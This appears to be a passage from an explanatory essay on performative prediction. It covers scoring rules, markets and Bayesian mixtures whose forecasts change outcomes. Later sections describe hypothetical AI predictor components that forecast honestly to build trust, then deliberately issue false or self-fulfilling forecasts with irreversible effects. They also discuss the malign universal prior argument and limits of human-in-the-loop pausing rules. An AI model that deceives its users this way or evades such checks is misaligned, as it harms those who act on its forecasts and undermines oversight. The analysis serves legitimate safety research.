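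With three outcomes, the exponential repair fails. An exponential that rises steeply in one direction has no curvature in the perpendicular direction, so it doesn't penalize errors there. The paper proves that no other strictly proper rule works either, because for any such rule, some response function of a given strength makes every optimal forecast wrong by more than a fixed amount. For weak responses, this amount shrinks only in proportion to the strength of the response.

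Errors also occur when feedback is weak and in randomly generated cases. Suppose the slope of φ is only 0.2 and the self-consistent forecast is 0.875. Under the quadratic score, the best announcement is 1, although the resulting chance is 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated worlds with five outcomes, where a randomly drawn matrix turned the announced probabilities into the actual ones. They drew 1,000 such worlds and kept the 948 in which the computer found an optimal forecast within two minutes. Measured as the straight-line distance between lists of probabilities, the optimal forecast was on average 0.100 from the chances it produced and 0.152 from the self-consistent forecast. The first distance exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the worlds. These are toy worlds with linear responses, so the averages are a poor guide to how wrong a real forecaster would be, but they suggest that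 a forecaster that takes full account of its own influence will ordinarily misstate the chances by a substantial amount.

### Fixed pay and audits

If no proper score is good enough, a client could add a penalty for misreporting. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, by Alan Chan, models an auditor who is more likely to catch a forecast the further it is from p, the probability of the event before anyone announces a forecast. The forecaster's expected reward is its expected score minus the expected fine.

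With the quadratic score, the shaky bank's slope of 0.8 and an expected fine of (k/2)(m − p)², any k above 1.2 makes the honest forecast optimal when p = 0.5. When p = 0.6, the best announcement for such k is 0.6 + 0.16/(k − 1.2), capped at 1. This is 0.76 for k = 2.2 and 0.616 for k = 11.2. The announcement gets closer to 0.6 as k grows but never reaches it, because the fine shrinks faster than the gain from steering as the lie gets smaller. Chan proves the same for every strictly proper rule whenever p is not 0, 0.5 or 1.

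Chan proposes dropping the score and paying the forecaster a fixed salary minus the expected fine. Only the fine depends on what the forecaster announces, so the best choice is to announce p. But the auditor must have some idea of p, which is what the client wanted to know. Chan acknowledges this, and adds that nobody knows how to fine an algorithm and that forecasters who start out ignorant also need an incentive to learn.

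It is also unclear whether an honest forecaster should report p or the self-consistent forecast. The two are equal in the bank example but differ in Chan's other model, in which confident forecasts make an event less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay home because victory looks assured. If p = 0.9, announcing 0.9 reduces the chance of victory to 0.644. The salary-and-fine scheme still rewards the forecaster for announcing 0.9, so the client gets a truthful report of the chance of victory before the announcement changed it.

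### Forecasts with conditions attached

When a forecast affects the outcome only by changing what people do, the forecaster can predict what will follow each possible reaction. The shaky bank is an example if it fails with probability 0.9 when depositors run and 0.1 when they don't, and the probability of a run equals the announced m. The bank's overall probability of failure is then 0.9m + 0.1(1 − m) = 0.1 + 0.8m. The conditional forecast "0.9 if there is a run, 0.1 if there isn't" remains correct however depositors react to it.

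Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij call such a target forecast-invariant. In their example, a forecast of many infections in an epidemic leads the government to impose distancing, which prevents them. A forecast of few infections leads to no distancing, and many people are infected. No unconditional forecast can come true, but the conditional forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" does. They also prove a converse. If all one knows is which variables can influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed only when every path of influence from the forecast to the outcome passes through the variables the forecast is conditioned on. Any other path, such as a side channel, removes the guarantee.

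The conditions that make a correct forecast possible do not give the forecaster a reason to announce it. Suppose a client chooses between two projects with chances of success of 0.5 and 0.25 and takes the one with the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the client takes the first project and the forecaster expects a log score of −0.693. If the forecaster claims that the first project has a chance of only 0.2 and reports the second honestly, the client takes the second and the forecaster expects a higher score, −0.562. The false forecast is never tested, because the client doesn't carry out the first project. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot rule out misreporting of this general kind, even when the target is forecast-invariant.

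One of their two remedies rewards the forecaster mainly for the client's results. In the example, it could receive 1 if the chosen project succeeds, plus 0.2 times a quadratic score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An honest forecast then earns 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 on average, while the lie earns 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 ≈ 0.41. The bonus for accuracy must be too small to outweigh a worse choice of project, so the client must know the smallest possible difference in value between any two options. The client must also be able to write down what it values. But this remedy helps with correct forecasts that do harm by prompting a bad action, a problem that rewarding accuracy alone does not address and that Boeken (2026) notes, with a medical case in mind, in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*.

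The other remedy scores only the gap between the forecast and the chances it brings about. For the quadratic score this gap is (f − q)², where f is the forecast and q the resulting chance. The client doesn't know q, but it can estimate the gap without bias if one forecast covers n ≥ 2 independent cases. If a fraction r of them turn out positive, the estimate is

(r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

Suppose the forecaster announces 0.9 for two shaky banks, and each then has a 0.82 chance of failing. The estimated penalty is 0.01 if both fail, 0.81 if neither does and −0.09 if one does. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.0064, the square of the 0.08 gap between the announced and actual chances. Announcing 0.5 gives an average penalty of zero, so the forecaster no longer gains by steering towards data that are easy to predict.

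The subtracted term estimates the uncertainty in the outcome, which an ordinary score counts against the forecaster. Comparing two hypotheses removes the same uncertainty exactly, after a single outcome and without an estimate. A client with only one forecaster needs repeated cases with the same forecast and the same true probability. If the forecasts are conditional, the client needs such cases for every condition that occurs. Even then, subtracting the term helps only if a correct forecast exists.

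### Traders who each own part of the price

Competition changes the incentives even when every participant tries to maximize its own score. Oesterheld and colleagues model a prediction market in which trader i owns a share w_i of the capital and submits a forecast p_i. The market price is Σ w_i p_i, which is the same formula as a mixture's announcement. The price influences the outcome, and the market scores each trader's own forecast with a strictly proper rule.

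A trader with a small share barely moves the price, so it has little to gain from anything but accuracy. The paper proves that in equilibrium the error of each trader's forecast is at most proportional to its share. For the shaky bank and the log score, a trader with share w misstates the chance by

0.8w × p_i(1 − p_i) ln(p_i / (1 − p_i))

which never exceeds 0.18w. A trader with 5 percent of the capital is therefore off by less than 0.01. If all traders are small, they all forecast nearly the same accurate number, and the price is close to self-consistent.

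Solving this condition for traders with equal shares shows how quickly the incentive to steer fades in the bank example:

| Number of traders | Price in the equilibrium with most steering | Chance of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.963 | 0.871 |
| 2 | 0.898 | 0.819 |
| 3 | 0.794 | 0.735 |
| 4 or more | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With two or three traders, 0.5 is also an equilibrium, and so are the mirror images of the steered prices. With four or more, 0.5 is the only equilibrium. This threshold depends on the response function. If the world reacted more strongly, it would take more traders to eliminate the other equilibria.

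If one trader is large, the guarantee covers only the small traders, who forecast the resulting chance almost exactly while the price remains wrong. Similarly, in the mixture of a manipulator and a free rider, the free rider correctly forecast a chance of 0.678, but the announced chance was 0.722.

The market theorem applies to traders who choose their forecasts to maximize their scores. Programs in a mixture need not choose anything, but the theorem still implies that a program with little weight could improve its own score very little by steering. It gives no such guarantee for a program with most of the weight. In a mixture, that program is constrained by comparison with its rivals. The traders face no such comparison, since each keeps its own score however well the others score.

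### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, builds the comparison into the reward. Each forecaster receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. With two forecasters, i and j, and the log score, a gain in predictability raises both scores equally and cancels, so the expected reward of i is

KL(q||p_j) − KL(q||p_i)

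This is also the expected change in the log odds between two hypotheses in a mixture. Hudson designs a reward to produce it, whereas in a mixture it follows from Bayes' rule.

A client again chooses an action after hearing a forecast for each option. Hudson's main theorem assumes the client judges each option by the most favorable forecast anyone gives for it, then takes the one that looks best. In every equilibrium between two or more forecasters, this client takes the action that is actually best, and every forecaster gives an honest forecast for that action.

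In the two-project example, suppose one forecaster again claims that the first project has a chance of only 0.2. Its rival says 0.5, so the client picks the first project anyway, and the liar loses KL(0.5||0.2) ≈ 0.223 nats to the rival. Exaggerating a bad project's chances fails for a similar reason. The client takes that project, and the forecaster who exaggerated loses to the one who forecast honestly. Forecasts for actions the client doesn't take remain largely untested, although picking at random among good options some of the time can extend the incentive for honesty to every option the client might pick.

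Hudson also proves that only zero-sum scoring achieves this, at least among rules that treat all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike. If the client averages the forecasts, as a mixture does, the result holds with two forecasters. With three or more, there can be equilibria in which every forecaster understates how good the best action is and no single forecaster can raise the average enough to change the client's choice. The result then holds only if groups of forecasters can deviate together or the client chooses partly at random whom to listen to.

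All these theorems assume that every forecaster knows the true chances. If the rival knows nothing and always announces 0.5, then KL(q||0.5) = ln 2 − H(q), so the uncertainty term H(q) no longer cancels. The informed forecaster's reward is then its ordinary log score plus a constant, and in the shaky bank example it will announce 0.96, as it would if it were alone. Zero-sum scoring therefore requires an informed rival, and the argument about mixtures requires a free rider for the same reason.

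Hudson tested the scheme on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let each network improve its training score by influencing a simulated client's choice of action. Networks trained with an ordinary log score became most accurate about the actions the client took, because they steered the client towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the client's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and the client's results kept rising.

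Another experiment started with networks that had already learned to steer. Training them against an identical copy reduced steering about as much as removing their influence on the client's choice from the training signal. Training them against a slightly different version, made by randomly switching off some of the network's units, reduced steering faster and further. Hudson suggests that the small disagreements led the client to try a wider range of actions. The two versions had almost the same knowledge, so the experiment shows that the method still works when forecasters differ slightly. It did not test a well-informed forecaster against an ignorant one, the case in which the formula predicts that steering will return.

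## When steering pays, and when a hypothesis steers at a loss

Zero-sum scoring does not deter steering when the rival forecaster is uninformed, and a mixture has the same weakness. A free rider cancels a manipulator's advantage only if it predicts the outcome that the manipulator brings about. A manipulator that can choose between outcomes can therefore gain by bringing about one that no rival predicts. Demski published this objection in 2020, the year after arguing that mixtures punish steering, and called the process Bayesian "evolving to extinction".

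### Surprises that one hypothesis arranges

Demski's example is the diagnostic log from earlier, in which people pay more attention to entries from hypotheses with more weight. A hypothesis that used the log to make the world more predictable would gain little, because its rivals would score better too. But if its message gets people to do something that it predicted and its rivals considered very unlikely, Bayes' rule moves weight from them to it.

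Suppose the mixture forecasts each week whether a company's shares will fall by 10 percent. Almost every hypothesis gives such a fall a probability of 1 percent. One hypothesis, with a weight of 0.1 percent, prints a rumor in the log that sets off heavy selling, and it gives the fall a probability of 99 percent. When the shares fall, its odds relative to the hypotheses that forecast 1 percent increase by a factor of 0.99/0.01 = 99.

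| Event | Manipulator's weight before | Mixture's forecast | Mixture's loss (nats) | Manipulator's weight after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.51 | 9.0% |
| Second | 9.0% | 9.8% | 2.32 | 90.7% |
| Third | 90.7% | 89.9% | 0.11 | 99.9% |

This is consistent with the log-odds identity. The manipulator forecasts the true chance, so its relative entropy is zero, and its rivals' is about 4.5 nats. Two premises of the argument fail here, because steering does not lower the manipulator's log score and the mixture contains no free rider.

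The reward for causing an event is larger when rival hypotheses gave that event a lower probability. The manipulator gains about 0.7 nats if they gave it 50 percent, 2.3 if they gave it 10 percent, and 4.6 if they gave it 1 percent. So when a mixture does reward steering, it favors steering towards events that looked improbable. The original worry was nearly the opposite, that hypotheses would steer towards data that is easy to predict.

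Demski compares this to a gene that makes its carriers emit a toxic gas, which harms everyone but carriers slightly less than others. If carriers leave 10 percent fewer offspring than before and everyone else leaves 20 percent fewer, the ratio of carriers to others rises by an eighth each generation while the population shrinks. Bayes' rule responds to relative accuracy the way natural selection responds to relative fitness. The weights in a mixture always add up to 1, so nothing in it can die out, and Demski admitted that the name was hyperbole.

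Demski concluded that such a system would end up dominated by hypotheses that make events as unpredictable as possible for the system, so long as some hypothesis in it can still predict them. But the dominance property limits how much a single manipulator can harm the mixture's accuracy, though it doesn't limit the shareholders' losses. The mixture can never fall more than ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats behind a hypothesis that started with a weight of 0.1 percent, and the three events in the table account for nearly all of that gap. After those events, the mixture forecasts the falls almost as well as the manipulator does.

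Several manipulators would have to surprise one another to keep surprising the mixture. Suppose two of them, A and B, start with equal weight and take turns, each causing an event that it gave 99 percent and the other gave 1 percent. Weight swings back and forth between them, and the mixture loses 2.3 nats a round on average, indefinitely, but so do A and B individually. A hypothesis that always forecasts 50 percent loses only 0.69 nats a round, so it would soon overtake both, and it is about as short as a program can be. Such a hedging hypothesis loses more when the questions are open-ended and the manipulators can choose among thousands of strange events, so it gives less protection there.

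### Is a log or a plan necessary?

When a reader asked whether the example needed a side channel, Demski replied that the same thing can happen without one, though the results are less clear. If people use the forecasts to make complicated decisions, hypotheses can affect one another through the consequences of those decisions.

The shaky bank shows why this is harder. A hypothesis with a weight of 0.1 percent can move the announcement by at most 0.001, which changes the bank's chance of failure by at most 0.0008, too little to cause a surprise. To cause one, it would need the chance of failure to jump at some threshold and the announcement to be close to that threshold already. Suppose a regulator closes any bank whose announced probability of failure exceeds 0.7, and the other hypotheses all forecast 0.695. A manipulator with a weight of 2 percent forecasts 0.99, which lifts the announcement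 to 0.7009, and the bank closes. The manipulator gains 0.35 nats on its rivals from the same forecast that closed the bank. Any rival that could predict whether the announcement would exceed 0.7 would have done just as well.

Commenters also discussed whether such a strategy requires planning. One wondered if a simple program could start writing random text to the log and gain weight without any reasoning about why this works. A second saw no reason for such a program to be selected. The first answered that a program that generates random text can predict that text better than other programs can, which is enough for it to gain weight if the log is part of the data to be predicted.

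If a program writes ten random bits to the log and the mixture must later forecast them, the program gains 10 ln 2 ≈ 6.9 nats on rivals that can only guess. That would raise its weight from 0.1 percent to about half in one step. The program needs no plan or model of people to do this. If the log affects the data only through its human readers, the program must also predict how they will react to the text, and a program that can do that is much closer to having a strategy.

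One reader doubted that any of this was a fault. The reader argued that a hypothesis can gain weight only if it contains information about the data that the others lack, which is what a mixture is meant to reward. But the reader agreed that it would be pathological if the hypothesis had created the facts it predicted, like someone who writes a story and then wins trivia contests about it.

This seems right as a description of the update. An arsonist forecasts fires better than the fire brigade does, and a mixture that gives the arsonist more weight will forecast fires more accurately. But the weight also brings influence. In Demski's example, people read the logs of the leading hypotheses more closely, so each success makes the next manipulation easier. Ordinary private knowledge has no such effect, since an astronomer's reputation for predicting comets doesn't cause more comets.

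### When a free rider can learn the trick

In a mixture of all programs, every manipulator of this kind has a near twin, which is the same program without the instruction that writes to the log. The twin is about equally long and makes the same forecasts, so it benefits from the manipulation from the first round. The update raises both programs' weights for predicting the event, regardless of which one caused it, so the ratio of their weights never changes. If they start out equal, they take over the mixture together and end with about half of the weight each.

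Randomness can break this tie in the manipulator's favor. Suppose the manipulator uses a random bit from the computer's hardware to decide which of two companies to start a rumor about. Its twin draws a separate bit and can't predict the choice, so its best option is to give each company even odds, and it falls behind by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats a round. Engineers could prevent this particular advantage by giving every program the same random bits.

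A free rider might also learn from experience. Suppose a hypothesis starts with the same weight as the manipulator and gives the first fall in the share price a probability of 1 percent, but forecasts as well as the manipulator from the second event onwards. After the first event, the manipulator has 99 times its weight, and that ratio is permanent as long as steering doesn't lower the manipulator's score. If steering lowered that score by 0.05 nats a round, the free rider would need another 92 rounds to draw level.

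How quickly a rival learns depends on when it receives each log entry. If engineers give the entry to all the hypotheses before they forecast, a rival that models people well can predict the reaction the first time. If the rival receives the entry only afterwards, it must rely on patterns in past events, and there are few of these if the manipulator never repeats itself.

A hypothesis could also lose less to a manipulator by giving strange events more probability in general. If it raised its forecast of the share-price fall from 1 to 20 percent, the manipulator's gain on it would shrink from 4.6 nats to 1.6. But the hypothesis would lose 0.21 nats in every week when nothing strange happens, so the change is only worthwhile where manipulation is fairly common.

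### Betting on what one controls

Demski noted that prediction markets have the same problem. A market on how long a public figure will live also rewards assassination, because the death is easier to control than to predict.

Suppose each trader i spreads all of its money over contracts on the possible outcomes, in proportion to the probability p_i(y) it gives each outcome y. The price m(y) of a contract on y is the traders' average forecast, weighted by money, and when y happens, trader i's money changes by a factor of p_i(y)/m(y). This is exactly Bayes' rule with money in place of weight. A trader who owns 0.1 percent of the money and secretly controls an event that the others give a 1 percent chance would own 9 percent after making it happen once and 91 percent after making it happen twice.

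People have already settled real bets by controlling the event. On October 30, 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a quarterly earnings call by reading out the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". According to Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), users of the betting platforms Kalshi and Polymarket had wagered $84,000 on which words people would say on the call. Anyone who knew in advance what Armstrong would say could have bought winning contracts without risk.

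Knowing an outcome in advance can be just as profitable as controlling it. *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) reports charges against a soldier for turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 on contracts predicting the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Advance knowledge of the capture would be enough to explain the winnings, whether or not the soldier helped bring it about.

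A bettor could also change the record of an event without changing the event itself. Polymarket reportedly settled bets on the temperature in Paris by a single sensor near Charles de Gaulle airport (Euronews, 2026). On April 6, 2026, the sensor's reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes, while other sources showed different figures, and one user made almost €30,000. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the French weather service has filed a complaint of tampering, but the tampering remains unproven. A mixture that learned from that sensor would give more weight to a hypothesis that forecast the jump, whether the hypothesis modelled the weather, the bettors or the sensor.

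Economists and computer scientists have looked for payment rules that avoid these incentives. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, consider a client who cares about the outcome and pays people to forecast it. They identify the proper scoring rules that never give a forecaster a reason to act against the client's interests.

For example, let q be the chance that a project succeeds. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecaster's expected score is −q(1 − q), which is −0.21 when q = 0.3. The forecaster can raise this to zero by sabotaging the project and forecasting failure. Now add a bonus of 1 if the project succeeds. The forecast doesn't affect the bonus, so the rule is still proper. But an honest forecaster's expected score is now q − q(1 − q) = q², so lowering q always reduces it.

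Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, a rule that never rewards harmful actions may have to pay about n times as much as one without that guarantee. In the example, each person who could sabotage the project would need a separate bonus.

A mixture cannot use this remedy, because a bonus added to every hypothesis's log score cancels, as a gain in predictability does. For the bonus to have an effect, engineers would have to give it only to hypotheses that helped bring about the good outcome, and Bayes' rule does not track which ones did.

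Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, show that when traders control an outcome, the market price can predict it accurately without reflecting their private information. In their model, Alice and Bob each hold private information about something such as the quality of a teacher. They trade one after the other in a market on the average of their two votes, and then they vote. Bob may not turn up to trade, in which case he votes honestly. If Bob is unlikely to trade, the price Alice sets reflects what she expects the votes to be. If he is likely to trade, the two collude without communicating.

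Under the log score, with the price starting at 0.5, Alice may move it to 0.2. Bob then moves it to 0, and both vote no. Alice earns 0.47 and Bob earns 0.22, which is what he could have earned by voting against her, so she has left him just enough to make agreement worthwhile. The final price matches the vote perfectly but gives no reliable information about the teacher. In this market the operator supplies the money that Alice and Bob divide, whereas two hypotheses that arranged an outcome together would divide weight taken from hypotheses that failed to predict it.

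### Spending a lead

All the manipulators so far gain weight by steering, or at least keep what they have. A hypothesis could also lose weight by steering, if it has enough weight to give some up and wants something other than weight. The update doesn't protect against this when the forecast is made, because it scores a hypothesis only after the outcome is known.

The weight it can spare works like a budget. Suppose a hypothesis leads its best honest rival by L nats, meaning that ln(w_i/w_j) = L, and that each round of steering costs it c nats relative to that rival. After n rounds its expected lead is L − nc, which reaches zero when

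n = L/c

In the rain example, A had 10,500 times B's weight after 50 days, a lead of 9.26 nats. The length of time such a lead lasts depends on how far the hypothesis departs from the truth:

| Kind of steering | Cost per round (nats) | Rounds until the lead is gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error of the bank manipulator when it has nearly all the weight | 0.029 | about 320 |
| Error of the bank manipulator at a weight of 0.2 | 0.185 | 50 |
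| Forecasting 99% for an event with a 1% chance | 4.5 | 2 |

A manipulator's rate of loss can change. In the bank example it rises as the manipulator's weight falls, so L/c overestimates how long the manipulator lasts if c is the initial rate. Outcomes also vary, so a lucky manipulator may last longer.

A hypothesis can also regain the lead it loses by steering. If its honest forecasts gain 0.185 nats a round on every rival, it can make a steering forecast that loses 4.5 nats about every 25 rounds without falling behind in the long run. This works only while it is the best honest forecaster. If a rival makes the same honest forecasts but never steers, the hypothesis never recovers those losses against that rival.

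A single forecast may be enough to steer events, though. To raise the mixture's announced probability from 0.1 to 0.9, a hypothesis that forecasts certainty needs about 89 percent of the weight, or a lead of 2.1 nats over all the others combined. If people respond by doing something irreversible, the consequences will remain even if the hypothesis loses all its weight the next day.

The delay before scoring can also be long. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a hypothetical case in which people ask a predictor what someone will conclude after thinking for a year in a sealed room, and act on its answer now. If a hypothesis with most of the weight has given them a false answer, they won't find out for a year.

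Sometimes the lie is never scored, as in the two-project example, where the client never carried out the project that the forecaster lied about. Then c is zero, and any lead, however small, is enough.

In a remark on Demski's Predict-O-Matic parable, Kosoy warned that some of a predictor's hypotheses might be intelligent agents with goals of their own. Such an agent could predict correctly to gain probability, then at a chosen moment make a prediction designed to have irreversible effects in its favor. If that prediction turns out false, the predictor will update against the agent, but perhaps too late. If it is self-fulfilling, the agent gains even more probability.

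Kosoy's hypothesis has "goals" in a stronger sense than the programs that merely tended to gain weight, because it contains something that chooses when to lie. Kosoy pointed to an argument that powerful predictors would come across such hypotheses in their ordinary search for good explanations.

### Agents inside a universal prior

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made that argument about the universal prior in a 2016 blog post. The universal prior is the set of starting weights that Solomonoff induction gives to programs. A program's weight halves with every extra bit of length and doesn't depend on how long the program takes to run. Xu (2020) sets out the steps of the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

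A short program can have very complicated consequences. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to their neighbors, fit into a few bytes, yet large patterns in it can carry out any computation. Some short programs therefore compute universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of them. Those beings could work out that their universe is simple, and that somebody elsewhere might be using a universal prior to make decisions. If they care about what happens elsewhere, they have a reason to influence those decisions. They could do so by controlling a part of their universe that a simple program would read off as its output. They would make that part display accurate predictions of what the decision-maker will observe, until a false prediction is useful to them.

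The argument requires such a program to compete with an honest one, despite how much it computes. The honest program has to describe the laws of our universe and then pick out one camera or keyboard in it, which may take many bits. In the other program, the beings choose what to predict. They can work out where important predictions are made and concentrate on those, and this reasoning adds nothing to the program's length because it happens while the program runs.

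Xu roughly estimates that specifying a universe with such beings takes 10 to 1,000 bytes, while the observations surrounding an important decision contain about a million bytes of information. The beings could also ignore most places that might use a universal prior. Xu guesses they would care about one universe in a million to one in a billion, and perhaps one decision in a thousand, so they could devote far more of their predictive weight to each of those. These figures are guesses, and Xu acknowledges this for several of them.

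If a program of this kind were 100 bits shorter than the best honest one, it would start with a lead of 100 ln 2 ≈ 69 nats. It would lose about 4.6 nats of that lead each time an event occurred that it had given a 1 percent probability and the honest program had predicted with near certainty. It could therefore make about 15 such confident false forecasts before the honest program caught up.

Xu argues that treachery need not make a program longer, because nobody has to write the lie into it. The lie follows from the beings' goals, which follow from the physics. Xu is replying to the objection that a program that predicts correctly for a million steps and then outputs a lie must specify the lie, so the version that never lies ought to be shorter and have more weight. This case differs most from the diagnostic log in that no single instruction produces the manipulation. Deleting one instruction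 from the log's manipulator made it harmless and left its length about the same, but making the beings honest might require a great deal of extra code.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, objects that the beings cannot know what they are trying to influence. No program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program cannot simulate anyone who uses it. They can only simulate people who use some practical substitute. A practical substitute would favor programs that run fast, and would give almost no weight to a program that has to compute an entire universe before it produces a forecast. On this view, the beings can influence the universal prior but cannot reason about it well enough to use that influence, and can reason about practical predictors but not influence them.

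A commenter replied that influence doesn't require simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how it decides whom to trust, and use that guess, without simulating it. This seems fair, but roughly guessing how one government decides is much easier than predicting another universe's future in enough detail to know which false forecast would help.

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to take the argument partly seriously after long dismissing it on the grounds that a sound method of inference should not be open to attack. Solomonoff induction treats its observations as a stream of data from anywhere, and its prior does not assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it observes. It therefore assigns low probability to the data coming from a robot or a laboratory, since they could have come from inside a star instead. A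 hypothesis about beings who care only about decision-makers explains why the data come from such a place with little added complexity.

Wyeth still thinks the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice, because the beings' universe would have to meet so many conditions. It must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have enough computing power to simulate other worlds. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing places they will never see, and may have to coordinate with others who are trying the same thing. Their hypothesis also loses weight in each round without an intervention. If it assigns an intervention a 1 percent chance each round, it loses about 5 nats of log weight over 500 such rounds. The loss is smaller if the hypothesis predicts interventions only at rare, important moments.

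In the comments on Wyeth's essay, one reader proposed considering only programs below a fixed length and running time, and noted that a limit on total loss similar to the dominance property still holds for such a mixture. Another replied that hypotheses with goals can stay well within this limit and choose when to make their false predictions. If the best honest program is 1,000 bits long, the limit is 693 nats, which leaves room for about 150 errors, at any time, in which the mixture gives 1 percent probability to an event the honest program predicted.

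Penalizing slow programs would exclude most simulated universes, but Xu cites Hubinger's argument that even a fast program might find and run a slower one with goals of its own. Kosoy, reviewing Xu's essay, thought the problem would arise for any sufficiently powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and forms hypotheses directly about its own observations. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also argues that the worry doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction.

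### Pausing when the leading hypotheses disagree

A learner doesn't have to announce a forecast every time. One commenter on Xu's essay suggested that an AI system could notice when its motives conflict and either decline to act or let a human supervisor decide. A learner using a mixture could similarly announce a forecast only when all hypotheses within some margin of the leading hypothesis roughly agree, and otherwise ask a person or wait for the outcome. The learner would then ask about a treacherous forecast instead of announcing it, as long as one honest hypothesis remained within the margin.

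Kosoy objected that no margin works. A system that pauses at every small conflict will always be paused. Kosoy expects malign hypotheses to have an astronomical lead, so they will win if the system ignores hypotheses far behind the leader.

Under a universal prior, a margin of 10 bits covers hypotheses with at least a thousandth of the leader's weight, so it is useless when the leader is 100 bits ahead. But a margin of 100 bits admits many programs that copy the leader and reverse its forecast on one particular round. Such a program needs only enough extra length to name the round and describe the reversal, and naming one round in a million takes about 20 bits. Every round would probably bring a new disagreement for longer than anyone could wait, and settling one would not remove the program that causes the next.

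The rule looks much better for a mixture of a thousand models with equal starting weights. Because no model starts with a lead, an honest model that forecasts as well as the leader has the same weight until the leader gives a deliberately false forecast. The two models then disagree, so the learner asks for the answer instead of announcing the false forecast, and the leader loses weight. This protection requires an honest model that forecasts as well as the treacherous one, and someone who can answer the learner's question before the decision has to be made.

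## Forecasts that make themselves true

In the earlier examples, manipulators lost weight only by making false forecasts. A hypothesis doesn't lose weight this way if its forecast becomes correct because the mixture announces it. Its relative entropy is zero, so no rival can gain on it in expectation, however much harm the announcement does.

Suppose depositors at a certain bank stay calm unless a trusted forecaster puts the probability of failure above 0.55. If they stay calm, the bank fails with probability 0.5. If they panic, it fails with probability 0.9:

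φ(m) = 0.5 if m ≤ 0.55, and 0.9 if m > 0.55

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 are both self-consistent. If one hypothesis, with weight w, always forecasts 0.9 and all the others forecast 0.5, the announcement is 0.5 + 0.4w, which exceeds 0.55 once w exceeds 0.125. Above that weight, the depositors panic and the hypothesis gains KL(0.9||0.5) ≈ 0.368 nats a round on its rivals. Below it, the depositors stay calm and the hypothesis loses KL(0.5||0.9) ≈ 0.511 nats a round.

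With the shaky bank, the free rider gained on the manipulator at every weight. Here, once depositors panic, the free rider can at best tie with the manipulator, which already makes the correct forecast of 0.9.

A hypothesis that starts below the threshold can still cross it by luck. While the bank's chances are even, each failure multiplies the hypothesis's odds against the others by 1.8 and each survival multiplies them by 0.2, so the odds stay the same on average, as in a fair bet. If the hypothesis starts with a weight of 0.01, five failures in a row take it past the threshold. By the earlier inequality for fair bets, its probability of ever crossing is at most 7 in 99. Bad luck can also bring it back down, but a hypothesis that has reached half the weight has at most a 1 in 7 chance of ever falling to 0.125.

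A free rider may even have two correct forecasts to choose from. Suppose it has weight 0.5, the manipulator has weight 0.05, and everyone else forecasts 0.5. If the free rider forecasts 0.5, the announcement is 0.52 and 0.5 is correct. If it forecasts 0.9, the announcement is 0.72 and 0.9 is correct. Knowing the response function and all the weights doesn't settle which forecast to make, and one of them causes a panic. A predictor could avoid the choice by reporting all the correct forecasts, but a hypothesis in a mixture has to give one number.

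The mixture can move toward data that are harder to predict as well as data that are easier. In the panic, it moved toward a failure rate of 0.9, which is easier to predict than 0.5. Suppose instead that the threshold is 0.85 and the two forecasts have equal weight. The announcement is then 0.7, depositors stay calm, and the hypothesis that forecasts 0.5 gains 0.511 nats a round. The mixture now moves toward a failure rate of 0.5, the least predictable rate for a yes-or-no event, and does so faster than it moved toward the panic. In both versions, weight moves toward the forecast that the current announcement makes true, so this problem differs from the original worry about learners that reward easy data.

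### Three correct forecasts for one bank

Smooth response functions can also have several self-consistent forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* gives the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function is

φ(m) = m − 1.5(m − 0.1)(m − 0.6)(m − 0.9)

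The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts is correct once announced. Retraining replaces m with φ(m), which multiplies a small deviation from any of these forecasts by the slope of φ there.

| Self-consistent forecast | Slope of φ | What retraining does to a small error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | shrinks it by 60 percent |
| 0.6 | 1.225 | enlarges it by 22.5 percent |
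| 0.9 | 0.64 | shrinks it by 36 percent |

Retraining therefore moves the forecast away from 0.6. Both the forecast and the bank's actual chance of a run end at 0.1 if the forecast starts below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it starts above. From 0.5, the next three forecasts are 0.476, 0.446 and 0.410, and the forecast reaches 0.116 after ten rounds. From 0.7, it reaches 0.880 after ten rounds.

The paper counts this in favor of retraining, because the predictor ends up honest and its forecast depends on historical accident rather than a search for a high score. A forecaster that picked the self-consistent forecast with the best expected score would never choose 0.6, because an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of its forecast and so is highest at one of the extremes. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 get the same expected log score, although depositors would not consider them equally good.

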